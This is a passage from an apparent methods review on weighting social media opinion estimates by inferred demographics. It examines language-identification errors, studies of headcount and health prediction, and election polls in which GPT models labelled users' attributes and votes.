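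People also change the language they post in. *The Invasion of Ukraine Viewed through TikTok* (2023) found that commenters who had used Ukrainian at least once shifted from Russian to Ukrainian during the invasion. If those who switch are the most pro-Ukrainian, average opinion among those still writing in Russian will become less pro-Ukrainian even if nobody changes their mind. *Longitudinal change in language behaviour during protests* (2021) reports that, during and after Ukraine's Euromaidan protests of 2013 and 2014, users who preferred Ukrainian switched languages more often than those who preferred Russian.

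Language is awkward to use as a stratum because weighting requires a matching population total. Wang and colleagues left education and income out of M3 because census figures for them are not widely available. Some censuses ask about mother tongue or the language spoken at home, but these are different measures from the language of a post, which is what an identifier detects.

Treating the language people post in as the language they speak at home can bias an estimate even when every post's language is identified correctly. Suppose half the people in a region speak language A at home and 70% of them support a policy. The other half speak B, and 30% of them support it, so overall support is 50%. All the B speakers post in B, and so do half the A speakers. In a representative sample, a quarter of users post in A, with 70% support, and three quarters post in B, with 43% support. The raw mean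 is the correct 50%. Weighting the two groups of users equally, to match the census figures for home language, raises the estimate to about 57%.

If the census has no matching category, it is safer to leave language out of the weights and to present any comparison by language as describing the platform's users. The alternative is to survey the population about which language they post in.

### Keeping people in the sample

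Training identifiers on the kind of text they get wrong has repeatedly improved them. Blodgett and colleagues retrained langid.py on tweets and raised its recall for English from 89% to 94%, with no loss of precision. For Indian languages written in Latin letters, Benton and colleagues generated training text with many spellings of the same word. This raised the F1 score from 0.75, the best published result, to 0.85, and adding real examples raised it to 0.88. *AfriHate* (2025), which presents a collection of hateful and abusive tweets in African languages, used its own identifier, adapted to social media, because existing ones were often inaccurate.

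Lowering the confidence threshold is easier but helps only with posts that the identifier classified with low confidence. No sensible threshold would include the post labeled Danish above, which was given less than a 0.1% probability of being English. Blodgett and colleagues found that even tweets that langid.py classified as non-English with more than 98% confidence were generally English.

Combining identifiers can help or hurt, depending on the rule. Blodgett and colleagues accepted a tweet as English if either langid.py or the neighbourhood-based word model classed it as English. Recall rose from 89% to 93% with no change in precision, and from 81% to 92% for tweets of up to five words. The opposite rule, which keeps a label only when two identifiers agree, would have excluded all the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian users, because OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID never agreed on any of them.

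When nearly all posts are in one language, it is sometimes best not to filter by language. The tweets that Blodgett and colleagues labelled by hand included 2,368 English and 80 non-English ones from the United States. The most accurate version of langid.py missed 3.2% of the English tweets, so it would have removed about 76 of them along with at most 80 non-English ones. In such a sample, a researcher can keep posts whose language is uncertain and have a multilingual model or a human coder judge the opinion. *Where in the World are You?* (2013) suggests pooling several posts by the same user, which gives the identifier more text.

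Whatever filter researchers use, they should examine what it discards. *Systematically Monitoring Social Media* (2018), a study of the 2017 German election, compared two filters on 500 German and 500 non-German tweets. Twitter's tags missed 15 of the German tweets. Selecting users who had set Twitter's interface to German missed 121, because many people who tweet in German use the site in another language. (The paper's percentages for these errors are a hundred times too small.)

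The harm from errors in identifying language depends on whose posts are lost, which an overall error rate does not show. *MindSET* (2025), a Reddit dataset for mental health research, reports that its identifier labelled 3.02% of the control group's content as not English, and a smaller share for users with a diagnosis. The researchers removed all of this content, so the control group lost proportionally more. The rates do not show how many of the removed posts were really in English. *AboutMe* (2024) grouped web pages by how their creators described themselves. When its researchers filtered out the pages that the language identifier CLD2 scored as least English, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were partly in another language, but identifiers had also mislabelled English passages that contained foreign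 names.

An auditor who knows the dialect can also correct an estimate by coding the opinions in a random sample of the discarded posts. In the example, coding 10 of the 40 posts dropped from group A and counting each one four times would, on average, bring the group's measured support back to 70%.

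## Does weighting by inferred attributes bring estimates closer to the truth?

Researchers can check a weighted estimate against an outside figure, such as a census count or an election result. Any difference that remains has two parts:

weighted estimate − truth = (estimate weighted on inferred attributes − estimate weighted on true attributes) + (estimate weighted on true attributes − truth)

The first bracket contains the effect of wrong labels. The second contains self-selection within strata, such as supporters of a policy posting more than opponents of the same age and gender, and any error in measuring the opinion itself. These errors can cancel, so if wrong labels push an estimate 4.5 points too high and self-selection pushes it 5 points too low, the estimate will be only half a point too low and will look accurate.

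To separate the two parts, a study must weight the same users twice, once by their true attributes and once by the inferred ones. None of the five studies below did this, although some came closer than others.

### Headcounts for European regions

Wang and colleagues used M3's labels to learn inclusion probabilities from places where a census gives the right answer. For people of age a and gender g, the inclusion probability is

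π(a,g) = M(a,g) / N(a,g)

where M is the number of Twitter users in the stratum and N the number of people. If π is 0.04, each user stands for 25 people. Suppose π is the same in every region of a country. The population of region i is then

Nⁱ = Σ Mⁱ(a,g) / π(a,g)

and a regression of regional populations on the number of users in each stratum gives 1/π as its coefficients. This model needs only the total population of each region.

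The researchers also tried a model in which the inclusion probability varies with the number of users:

πⁱ(a,g) = Mⁱ(a,g)^ν × f₁(a) × f₂(g)

Substituting this into the definition of π and taking logarithms gives

log Nⁱ(a,g) = (1 − ν) × log Mⁱ(a,g) − log f₁(a) − log f₂(g)

The model sets the log of the number of people in a stratum equal to a multiple, ν, of the log of the number of users, plus one adjustment for age and one for gender. If ν is 0.5, a region with four times as many users in a stratum as another region is predicted to have twice as many people in it. Fitting this model requires census counts for every combination of age and gender. In all the models, the coefficients could differ between countries.

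Wang and colleagues used data on 3.2 million users who tweeted between September 2015 and January 2016, and 2011 census figures for small regions in 30 European countries. They left out one region at a time, fitted each model to the remaining regions and predicted the missing region's population.

| Information in the model | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|
| Number of users | 88% |
| Users by age, or users by gender | about 60% |
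| Users by age and gender combined | 54% |
| The same, with census counts by age and gender, on a log scale | 33% |

M3's labels clearly helped to predict how many people live in a region. It is less clear why the last model did so much better than the one before. Wang and colleagues warn that they could not separate the effect of the extra census data from the effect of using logarithms. A regression on raw counts minimizes errors in the number of people, so large cities dominate it and its percentage errors in small regions can be huge. A regression on logs minimizes something closer to proportional error, which is nearer to what the test scored. A log model without age and gender would have shown how much of the gain came from using logs alone.

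The inclusion probabilities did not carry over well to new countries. When the researchers left out every region of a country, the best model's error rose to 81%. That was not much lower than the 88% error from user numbers alone in the easier test. Leaving out one stratum everywhere, such as women aged 30 to 39, made little difference.

### Why a good headcount does not guarantee a good opinion estimate

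Wang and colleagues conclude that their method provides "demographic corrections for all downstream measurements", but they tested it only on headcounts. A regression can predict headcounts well even when the classifier makes errors, because its coefficients can compensate for them.

The earlier example with two age groups shows how. Suppose a region has 10,000 people, half young and half old, and 1,000 of them are users, 800 young and 200 old. Each young user then stands for 6.25 people and each old user for 25. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the young users and 60% of the old ones, so it labels 800 users young and 200 old.

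If recall is the same in every region, a regression of total population on the labelled counts will produce coefficients of 2.5 for users labelled young and 40 for users labelled old, instead of 6.25 and 25. These coefficients compensate for the labelling errors. A young user has a 90% chance of counting as 2.5 people and a 10% chance of counting as 40, which averages 6.25. For an old user the average is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 40 = 25. The predicted population is 800 × 2.5 + 200 × 40 = 10,000, which is correct, and the prediction would also be correct on average in regions with a different age mix. But the coefficients imply inclusion probabilities of 40% for the young and 2.5% for the old, while the true probabilities are 16% and 4%.

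These coefficients leave the opinions within each labelled group unchanged. Support is still 67% among users labelled young and 52% among those labelled old, instead of the true 70% and 40%. The effect on the overall estimate depends on how the labelling errors are related to opinion. The table compares weights fitted to the total population with weights that match each labelled group to its own census count, which is roughly what the log model does. True overall support is 55%.

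| Errors among old users | Weights fitted to total population | Weights fitted to each age group |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to opinion | 55% | 59.5% |
| Opponents easier to recognise | 46% | 55% |
| Supporters easier to recognise | 64% | 64% |

In the top row, the weights fitted to the total population correct the overall estimate completely, because the extra weight on users labelled old makes up for the young people among them. In the middle row, the same weights overshoot by 9 points. The labelled counts are identical in all three rows, so a researcher could not tell from any test on headcounts which row applies. The model that best predicts headcounts may also not give the best estimate of opinion.

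The coefficients in Wang and colleagues' models therefore reflect both how likely people in a stratum are to use Twitter and how likely M3 is to label them correctly. The study does not separate self-selection from labelling error.

### Two labellers of different quality, with similar results

Yildiz, Munson and colleagues (2017), in *Using Twitter data for demographic research*, measured labelling error. They studied 22,356 users who had tweeted from South East England in the summer of 2014 and estimated their age and sex in two ways. They paid crowd workers to judge each user's profile and one tweet, and they ran the profile picture through the face-analysis software Face++. They also looked up 250 randomly chosen users on LinkedIn, electoral rolls and personal websites to find their real age and sex.

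They report that the crowd workers were right about age in 60.8% of cases and Face++ in 40.4%. These figures include accounts whose correct label was "not a person/unknown". For the 181 people whose age the researchers could establish, the results are worse:

| True age | People | Correct, crowd workers | Correct, Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 to 29 | 63 | 46 | 15 |
| 30 to 39 | 66 | 33 | 16 |
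| 40 to 49 | 27 | 9 | 2 |
| 50 to 59 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 or over | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 181 | 94 (52%) | 36 (20%) |

Face++ did so badly partly because fewer than half of the 250 accounts had a picture it could use. Both methods did worst on older people. The labels may also have misrepresented the sex ratio. The researchers found 2.7 men for every woman among the users they looked up, but the crowd workers' labels gave only about 1.5 in the full sample. Each woman would get a weight of about 1.9 under the first ratio and about 1.3 under the second. The two samples may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

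Yildiz and colleagues then used raking to adjust the labelled counts to official population estimates. They tried several versions, which matched the official totals by age, by age and sex, or by age and local authority (the region has 67). They compared the resulting counts for specific groups, such as men in their thirties in Southampton, with the official figures. The best version matched both the age-by-sex totals and the age-by-local-authority totals.

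According to the paper's conclusion, the estimates were within 5.7% of the official figures with the crowd workers' labels and within 8.9% with those from Face++. Its detailed results suggest a smaller difference between the two. With the crowd workers' labels, the estimates for women aged 50 and over were on average 8.9% too low. With Face++, the largest average error was 9.0%, for men in the same age group. The population counts were thus almost equally accurate whether the labeller was right about the age of 52% of people or only 20%.

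This result reflects the design of the test more than the accuracy of the labels. The researchers adjusted the counts to the official figures and then checked them against the same figures, a weakness they acknowledge. Once the totals by age and sex and by age and authority are fixed, the Twitter data affect only how the sex ratio within an age group varies between authorities. Such ratios usually vary little, so even a sample with the same number of users in every cell would probably have done well. The researchers also averaged errors across authorities, which lets positive and negative errors cancel.

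Yildiz and colleagues treat wrong labels and self-selection as separate sources of bias, and present their adjustment as a way to correct for self-selection. They did not use the error rates from the 250 users to correct the labels, and they had no opinion data. They suggest how to extend the method to a variable measured on Twitter, but advise caution because that variable may not be related to age, sex and location.

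### When weighting made predictions worse

*Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that weighting on inferred attributes can make estimates less accurate. The study used tweets from 6 million users in 2,041 US counties to predict four county figures: deaths from heart disease, suicides, average life satisfaction and the share of adults in poor or fair health. The last two come from surveys.

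The researchers inferred each user's age, gender, income and education from the words in their tweets. They used post-stratification to weight each county's users to match census figures, then calculated weighted averages of word use. They fitted a regression relating word use to each outcome in 90% of the counties and used it to predict the outcome in the rest. If weighting made the users' language more representative, the predictions should correlate more closely with the real figures.

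The unweighted predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the real figures. This fell to 0.487 with weighting on age and to 0.541 with raking on all four attributes. Life satisfaction fared worst, with its correlation falling from 0.445 to 0.239 after weighting on age. Only weighting on education clearly helped on average, raising the correlation to 0.648.

Giorgi and colleagues identified two causes. The first is shrinkage. Their age model, like many, limits the size of its coefficients to avoid fitting noise, which pulls its predictions towards the average age in its training data. The median predicted age in a typical county was 22, whereas Pew's national survey figures put the median for US Twitter users at about 29. The second is that many strata contain few users, since some counties have only 100 in total.

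The two problems reinforce each other. Suppose 20% of a county's population is 65 or over, but only 8 of its 100 users are. Correct labels would give each of these 8 users a weight of 2.5 (20% divided by 8%). If the model labels only one of them correctly and the other seven as younger, that one user gets a weight of 20 and accounts for a fifth of the county's weighted language.

The researchers' remedy for shrinkage, **estimator redistribution**, stretches the predicted ages until their distribution matches that of real Twitter users. Suppose surveys show that 40% of users are aged 18 to 29, and that the youngest 40% by predicted age have predictions between 18 and 22. The method maps the range from 18 to 22 onto the range from 18 to 30:

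(predicted age − 18) / (22 − 18) = (new age − 18) / (30 − 18)

A user with a predicted age of 21 gets a new age of 27. The method then repeats this process for each following age band.

Redistribution spreads users more evenly over the age bands, which makes extreme weights rarer. But it keeps users in the same order of inferred age, so an older person who writes like a teenager still counts as one of the youngest. The two-group example also showed that an opinion estimate can still be biased when the age distribution is correct.

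There are two remedies for sparse strata. Adaptive binning merges neighbouring age or income bands until each has a minimum number of users, such as 50. Informed smoothing adds k imaginary users to each county, distributed like its population:

share of users in stratum = (users in stratum + k × population share) / (users in county + k)

With k = 10, the share of users labelled 65 or over in the example rises from 1% to 2.7% (3/110), and the weight of the single recognised user falls from 20 to about 7. As k grows, all the weights approach 1, which is the same as not weighting.

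The table gives the average correlation across the four outcomes, for comparison with 0.640 without weights.

| Attributes used for weighting | Standard method | With redistribution | With redistribution and at least 50 users per band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.487 | 0.587 | 0.624 |
| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| All four, by raking | 0.541 | 0.588 | 0.634 |

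Redistribution recovered about two thirds of what weighting on age had lost, but results that had been no better than the unweighted one stayed that way. The main gains came from merging bands and smoothing. After trying many combinations, Giorgi and colleagues recommend using all three remedies together, with weights based on income and education. They dropped age and gender because these did not improve the predictions.

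The best models explained 53.0% more of the variance in life satisfaction than the unweighted model, and 17.8% more on average across the four outcomes. Life satisfaction accounts for most of that average, since the gains for the other three were about 4%, 5% and 9%. The researchers chose the settings that scored best on these same outcomes, so the gains would probably be smaller for a new outcome.

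Age may still matter for opinion estimates despite this result. Three of the four outcomes were already adjusted for age, which left less for age weights to correct. The regression was also fitted to the real county figures, so it could compensate for any bias that was similar everywhere, such as Twitter's young user base. Opinion researchers usually have no true figures to fit a model to. An earlier study by Aron Culotta weighted on predicted gender and race and improved predictions for 20 of 27 health variables, but it covered only the 100 most populous counties, where sparse strata are less of a problem.

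This study comes closest of the five to isolating labelling error, because redistribution changes only the labels. The improvement from 0.487 to 0.587 suggests that distorted age labels caused much of the inaccuracy. But the researchers did not have the users' real ages, so they could not show how well weighting would have worked with correct labels, or how much self-selection bias would have remained.

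### Presidential approval on Twitter

In *Less is more*, Barberá (2016) compared weighted opinion estimates from tweets with polls over time. The classifiers, trained on users matched to voter records, inferred gender, age, race, party and income from the accounts a user followed. Barberá did not infer these attributes from tweets because the tweets also supplied the opinions.

These classifiers varied in accuracy. On matched users that Barberá kept out of the training data, they were right about gender in 85% of cases and about age, in three bands, in 64%. They were right about party in 52% of cases, compared with 38% for always guessing the most common category. For income the figures were 47% and 43%, so the income labels provided very little information.

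Another program rated whether each tweet about President Obama expressed support, with an accuracy of 72%. Barberá then applied a simple form of MRP, regressing these ratings on the users' class probabilities:

support in tweet = α + β₁ × gender + β₂ × race + β₃ × party + β₄ × age + β₅ × income

The weighting uses a set of probabilities for each attribute instead of a single label, so the estimate reflects some of the classifier's uncertainty. The population shares came from a survey of more than 50,000 people.

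In 2015 the weighted Twitter series correlated at 0.70 with Obama's net approval in the polls. Over the whole period to August 2016 the correlation was −0.16, because his approval rose in the polls during 2016 but not on Twitter. The correlations for support of the presidential candidates were 0.76 for Hillary Clinton and 0.53 for Donald Trump. Barberá concludes that weighted tweets are not a good replacement for surveys but might give early warning of changes in opinion.

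A correlation measures whether two series move together, not whether either is at the right level. An estimate that was always 20 points too low could still have a correlation of 1 with the polls. If the mix of users is stable, the bias from an unrepresentative sample may be nearly constant and hardly affect the correlation. Barberá also compared only the weighted series with the polls, so we can't tell from these figures whether weighting helped.

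The labels may have been much less accurate for typical users than for those matched to voter records. Barberá asked crowd workers to judge the age of a random sample of US users from their names and profile pictures. They could judge the age of 1,329 users and put 9% of them at 40 or over. The classifier gave the same label to 89% of these older users, but the crowd workers had put only 12% of all the users it labelled 40 or over in that group. It must have given that label to roughly two thirds of the sample. Yildiz and colleagues found that crowd workers make mistakes too, but errors on this scale would put mostly younger people in the oldest stratum.

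Some of the disagreement with the polls was unrelated to demographics. The Twitter series peaked in July 2015, apparently because people were celebrating the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Labelling error, self-selection and errors in measuring support are mixed together in these results. Barberá acknowledges the labelling problem and suggests surveying Twitter users to compare their answers with the classifiers' predictions.

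### Election polls posted on Twitter

The most impressive figures come from Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls*. They collected 1,753 polls in which Twitter users asked others questions such as "Who has your vote?" about the 2016 or 2020 presidential election. Using poll votes avoids having to infer opinions from tweets. The polls skewed heavily toward Trump, whose median share was about 60% in both years.

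Voters in Twitter polls are anonymous, so the researchers used the people who had retweeted or liked each poll as stand-ins. They inferred these users' age and gender with M3, their ideology from the accounts they followed and their location from their profiles. They then fitted a regression with one observation per poll:

share for Trump = β₀ + Σ β(g) × share of engaged users in group g

In 2020, a poll whose engaged users included 10 points more Republicans and 10 points fewer moderates showed about 4 points more support for Trump. To estimate the election result, Scarano and colleagues replaced each group's share of engaged users with its share of actual voters, taken from exit polls. Their estimates were off by 0.9 percentage points in 2016 and 1.9 in 2020.

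The estimates were fairly stable when the minimum number of votes per poll changed. The researchers used polls with at least 50 votes, which left 139 polls for 2016 and 641 for 2020. Other minimums, up to 100 votes for 2016 and 500 for 2020, gave errors of 1 to 4 points. The error rose sharply when fewer than 100 polls remained.

The estimates for individual groups were much worse. Estimated support for Trump within groups defined by age, gender, ideology or location differed from exit polls by 8 to 10 points on average. The overall error could be as small as 1 or 2 points only because errors in different groups offset each other. That may not happen in the next election, and two elections are too few to show that it usually does.

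Ideology appears to account for most of the effect of weighting. It had by far the largest coefficients, which is unsurprising because it is so closely related to the vote. A researcher who weighted on age and gender alone could not expect the same result. The population shares came from exit polls, which take place on election day, so the method as tested could not have forecast either election.

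The method also defines each group one way when fitting the coefficients and another way when applying them. The researchers fitted the regression to inferred group shares, dividing their ideology scale into three equal parts and calling the users in them Democrats, moderates and Republicans. Errors in those shares can distort the coefficients. They then applied the coefficients to shares from exit polls, which ask voters about their views.

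The study's check on its labels was lenient. One coder looked at 239 accounts alongside the software's labels and judged whether the labels seemed right, agreeing with 91% of those for age and 88% of those for gender. People accept a plausible label more readily than they arrive at it independently, and the real ages were unknown. The check also didn't test whether engaged users resemble the poll's voters. The researchers' bot detector classified 17% of retweeters as likely bots, and people who retweet a poll may differ from those who only vote in it. The study therefore cannot separate labelling error from self-selection, or either of them from the error of using engaged users as stand-ins for voters.

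The journal version, *Analyzing Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls*, omits the weighted election estimates. It describes weighting as promising but a thorough evaluation as beyond its scope. It also selects polls by how many people engaged with them instead of how many voted. With this change, the 2016 coefficient for men shrank from −0.12 to −0.02 and that for users aged 40 and over from 0.10 to 0.06, though neither was statistically significant in either version.

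## What happened when language models labelled users for election polls?

A general-purpose language model can replace the separate programs that Barberá and Scarano and colleagues needed. It can use a user's profile and posts to fill in something like a survey form with the user's age, income and vote. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, used this method to estimate the result of the 2020 US presidential election in every state. Royal Society Open Science published the final version in March 2026. Cerina and Duch also paid people to label nearly all the same users, so their study shows how much an estimate can change when little besides the labels changes.

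### One set of users, labelled twice

Between July and November 2020, Cerina and Duch collected 3 million English-language tweets that mentioned Trump or Biden. From the 492,539 people who posted them, they drew 4,459 who had tweeted at least ten times. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, each user's profile text and last ten tweets. The model chose a category for gender, age, ethnicity, household income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 vote, and a separate prompt assigned each user to a state. Crowd workers labelled 4,293 users, 94% of whom were also in the model's sample. The workers saw the same text plus pictures and some account details. Labelling cost about $1.50 per user with crowd workers and less than one cent with the model.

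Both labellers inferred demographics and vote from the same posts, which Wang and colleagues had designed M3 to avoid. With a language model, each answer also influences the next. Cerina and Duch expected that after writing "highly educated" the model would be more likely to write "Democrat", whatever the tweets contained. They therefore randomised the order of the questions, so that no attribute always came first. This doesn't make the labels independent, because in the reverse order "Democrat" may make "highly educated" more likely. Either way, the labels would exaggerate the link between education and vote, which is a form of opinion-dependent error.

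### How much the model and the workers disagreed

Without the users' true attributes, Cerina and Duch could only compare the two sets of labels. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one category is very common, so they fitted a model to the whole table of counts. For users whom the workers put in category A and the language model in category B:

expected count = overall level × workers' tendency to use A × model's tendency to use B × (1 + r, if A and B are linked)

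Two categories are linked if they occur together more often than expected from how often each labeller uses each category, and r measures how much more often. When the labellers agree beyond chance, most links are between matching categories, such as when both choose "aged 25 to 34". The statistic φ measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that matching and non-matching categories are equally likely to be linked. It was between 0.25 and 0.5 for every attribute except education, where it was close to zero.

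The model and the workers usually agreed on which candidate a user supported. In Cerina and Duch's table for the 2020 vote, which covers 3,537 users, they chose the same candidate 97% of the time when both chose Biden or Trump. They agreed much less on who would vote. The workers classed 354 users as non-voters, and the model agreed on only 71 of them.

Cerina and Duch calculated how a sample of 1,000 users would change if the language model replaced a human labeller, and found large differences for demographics. They compared the model with a hypothetical second human who agreed closely with the first and used each category equally often.

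| Attribute | Change per 1,000 users with the language model |
|---|---|
| Gender | 55 more women |
| Age | 402 fewer aged 18 to 44, 303 more aged 45 to 54, 159 more aged 55 to 64, 60 fewer in the oldest band |
| Household income | 590 more at $100,000 or above |
| Education | 183 more graduates |
| 2016 vote | 264 fewer Democratic voters, 190 more non-voters |

The change in gender could be due to chance, and the totals for ethnicity and 2020 vote did not change significantly.

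These figures show how often the labellers disagreed, but not which of them was wrong. Yildiz and colleagues found that crowd workers were right about age for only about half of the people whose age could be checked, so their labels are a poor standard. But the two sets of labels differ on income for more than half the sample, so at least one set must put a large number of people in the wrong stratum.

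### How accurate the estimates were

Cerina and Duch used MRP to turn each set of labels into estimates for the 50 states and Washington, DC. They defined 117,844 strata by state, gender, ethnicity, age, education, income and 2016 vote. They also ran MRP with only five posts per user, which allowed a sample of 30,154 users. Finally, they applied it to a survey of the crowd workers and to the American National Election Studies (ANES), an expensive survey based on random sampling. In both surveys, people reported their own attributes.

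The table compares the estimated margin between Trump and Biden in each state with the actual margin. Root-mean-square error is a kind of average error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Source of the estimate | Root-mean-square error | Average error | Results inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, ten posts | 6 points | 5 points towards Biden | 65% |
| Language model, five posts | 10 points | 9 points towards Biden | 14% |
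| Crowd workers' labels, ten posts | 11 points | 9 points towards Biden | 47% |
| Survey of the crowd workers | 9 points | 0 | 84% |
| ANES survey | 3 points | 0 | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight forecast | 5 points | 4 points towards Biden | 88% |

With ten posts per user, the language model's labels gave estimates almost as accurate as those of FiveThirtyEight, a leading forecaster that combined many polls. However, the 90% intervals contained the result in only about 33 of the 51 cases, when they should have done so in about 46. With five posts per user and almost seven times as many users, they contained it in only 7. A larger sample narrows the intervals without removing bias, as Meertens and colleagues showed for counts. The regression also treats every label as correct, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about which stratum each user belongs in.

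With the same regression and mostly the same users, the error was 6 points using the language model's labels and 11 using the crowd workers' labels. Cerina and Duch conclude that the model labelled people better, and suggest that the workers tired of a long and demanding task. They also point out that estimates from the workers' labels and from the five-post labels showed Trump's support declining during the campaign, while those from the ten-post labels and outside polls did not.

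Better labelling is a plausible explanation for the gap, but a poll's accuracy is weak evidence for it because errors in different labels can offset each other. The vote totals probably don't explain the gap, since they were similar. In the comparison table, the workers counted 2,197 Biden and 969 Trump voters, and the model counted 2,134 and 1,009. The two sets of labels more likely spread those votes differently across the strata. Cerina and Duch replaced all the labels at once, so it is unknown which ones caused the gap.

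### Why distorted labels could still give a good poll

In the 2023 version of the study, Cerina and Duch argued that errors about individuals matter less once researchers average over many people. This is true of random errors in opposite directions, but not of a tendency to put people in the top income band. Other features of the method probably did more than averaging to protect the estimates.

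One is a correction for selection by vote. By the language model's count, Biden had 68% of the two-party vote in the comparison table. In the election he had 52%. Part of this gap could remain within every stratum, where ordinary weights can't reach it. Cerina and Duch adapted a correction that Gary King and Langche Zeng had developed for studies of rare events:

correction = log (share of a candidate's supporters who are in the sample / share of everyone else who is in the sample)

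The regression includes this term when it is fitted to the sample and leaves it out when it predicts support in the population. Suppose a candidate has 75% support in the sample but 50% in the country. The odds are 3 to 1 in the sample and 1 to 1 in the country, so supporters are three times as likely as others to be in the sample. The correction divides the odds in every stratum by three. A stratum with 90% support (9 to 1) drops to 75% (3 to 1), and one with 50% drops to 25%.

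Researchers can calculate the correction only if they already know each candidate's national support. Cerina and Duch took it from FiveThirtyEight's national figures, averaged over the campaign. Conventional polls therefore supplied much of the information about overall support, and the tweets mainly had to supply the differences between strata. The correction was incomplete, since the estimates still favoured Biden by 5 points.

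Cerina and Duch tested the correction on 150 simulated populations. Compared with random sampling, sampling that depended on how people voted added 9.3 points of bias without the correction and 1.5 points with it. The simulations used the true national shares. They also contained no wrong labels, so they don't show how well the correction works when half of the people placed in a stratum belong in another.

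Another protection is that the regression uses facts about each state, including its 2012 and 2016 results and its shares of white, evangelical and college-educated residents. State results change slowly. Cerina and Duch calculated the error of a forecast that used no tweets or labels and just added the same national change to each state's 2016 result. The error was 3 points, half that of their poll. The forecaster would have had to know the true national change in advance, but the calculation shows that state margins are easy to predict once the national level is right.

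A harder test is to predict which states moved more than the country as a whole. Estimates based on the language model's labels explained 22% of this variation for the Democratic vote and a little over 40% for the Republican vote, against about 60% for each in FiveThirtyEight's estimates. Estimates based on the crowd workers' labels explained 13% and 8%, respectively. The model's labels therefore seem to have added information, although some of the explained variation may come from the state characteristics.

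The strata also included each person's 2016 vote. Most people who voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 preferred Biden in 2020 whatever their income, so placing them in the wrong income band changes the estimate little. How much this helps depends on the accuracy of the labels for past vote, and the model's labels also differed widely from the workers' there.

The language model may also have benefited from hindsight, because its training data ran to September 2021 and so included the election result. Cerina and Duch accept that this could have affected the labels, but find it far-fetched that a model labelling users one at a time would adjust its answers to fit the national outcome.

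The results don't show how much each of these features contributed. Running the same regression on the X users without the correction, and again after randomly shuffling the demographic labels, would have helped. If the shuffled labels had done as well as the real ones, the accuracy of the labels would hardly have mattered for this election, and the result would be little guide to how well the method estimates opinions for which no past vote or national poll exists.

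### Polling an election before it happened

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) ran five polls during the 2024 US presidential campaign, which removed the advantage of hindsight. It labelled users with a version of GPT-4o whose training ended in October 2023. It also did not use the correction based on national polls.

Each poll started with two kinds of search on X for posts from the previous week. One search covered all the candidates together, because separate searches would have found too many supporters of minor candidates. The others used randomly chosen trending topics, to reach people who seldom post about politics. The software removed accounts with no stated location and accounts already used in the past 30 days. It then used GPT-4o to judge whether each remaining account belonged to a real person living in the United States.

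Cerina then set quotas using a target sample drawn from census data, which had been extended with survey data on how people voted in 2020. One quota, for example, was the number of white women aged 25 to 34 with a given income and past vote. GPT-4o inferred these attributes from each user's profile and usually a single post, and the software kept the user only if the matching quota was not yet full. GPT-4o then received the profile picture and 20 recent posts of each user kept, or 40 posts if the user came from a trending topic, and labelled all the attributes again, along with the 2024 vote.

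Selecting people by inferred attributes was riskier in PoSSUM than in the surveys described earlier, because PoSSUM had neither known sampling rates nor self-reported ages. Suppose 500 of 10,000 available users are 65 or over. A model correctly labels 60% of them (300) as 65 or over and wrongly gives the same label to 3% of the other 9,500 (285). If the software fills its quota for older people from these 585 users, the number counted as older will match the census, but nearly half of them will be under 65.

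To label users' 2024 vote, Cerina used four versions of the prompt and took the majority answer. One version included past election results from the user's state, and another asked for the vote after the demographic attributes. Cerina hoped this would pull the guesses towards realistic totals. Asking for the vote after the attributes also means that a wrong guess about someone's ethnicity or income can lead to a wrong guess about their vote.

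Finally, Cerina used MRP to weight the sample by state, sex, age, ethnicity, income and 2020 vote. The regression again included past state results.

### How the 2024 estimates compared with the results

The last poll, in late October, used about 1,050 users. It put Trump's chance of winning at 65% and predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada. But most states are easy to call. Only six changed hands between 2020 and 2024, so predicting that every state would vote as it did in 2020 would have got 45 right.

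The margins were less accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 7.3 points and an average error of 2.6 points against Trump. Only 61% of the results fell inside the 90% intervals. In the seven most competitive states the error was about 3 points, although the poll didn't rank those states correctly. The large misses were mostly in safe states, whose estimates were too close to the national average. Cerina attributes this to the regression, which pools information across states. Labelling errors unrelated to opinion could have contributed, because they also make groups look more alike.

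Conventional pollsters were not clearly more accurate than PoSSUM. In states that both PoSSUM and the pollster had polled, PoSSUM's error on the margin was 1.1 points lower than YouGov's, 0.5 points lower than that of The New York Times and Siena College, and 2.2 points higher than AtlasIntel's.

Estimates for some groups were far off. The table shows how much the margin moved towards Trump between 2020 and 2024. It compares the national estimate with the election result, and the group estimates with averages of other polls.

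| Group | PoSSUM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Men | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Women | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Black voters | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Hispanic voters | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| College graduates | 3.5 | 13.5 |

The gap for the youngest voters is partly an artefact of the wider age bands many pollsters use. The gap for Hispanic voters is harder to dismiss. YouGov also underestimated their shift, but only by about 6 points.

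Cerina suggests that GPT-4o may have labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white, either because they did not fit its stereotypes or because it inferred from their support for Republicans that they did not belong to a minority. In a hypothetical sample of 200 Hispanic voters, 90 support Trump and 110 support Harris. If the model labels half of the Trump voters and 90% of the Harris voters as Hispanic, the Hispanic stratum will contain 45 Trump voters and 99 Harris voters, and Trump's share will fall from 45% to 31%. Weighting the stratum to its census share then carries the error into the estimates for states with many Hispanic voters, such as Nevada and Arizona, where PoSSUM was too favourable to Harris.

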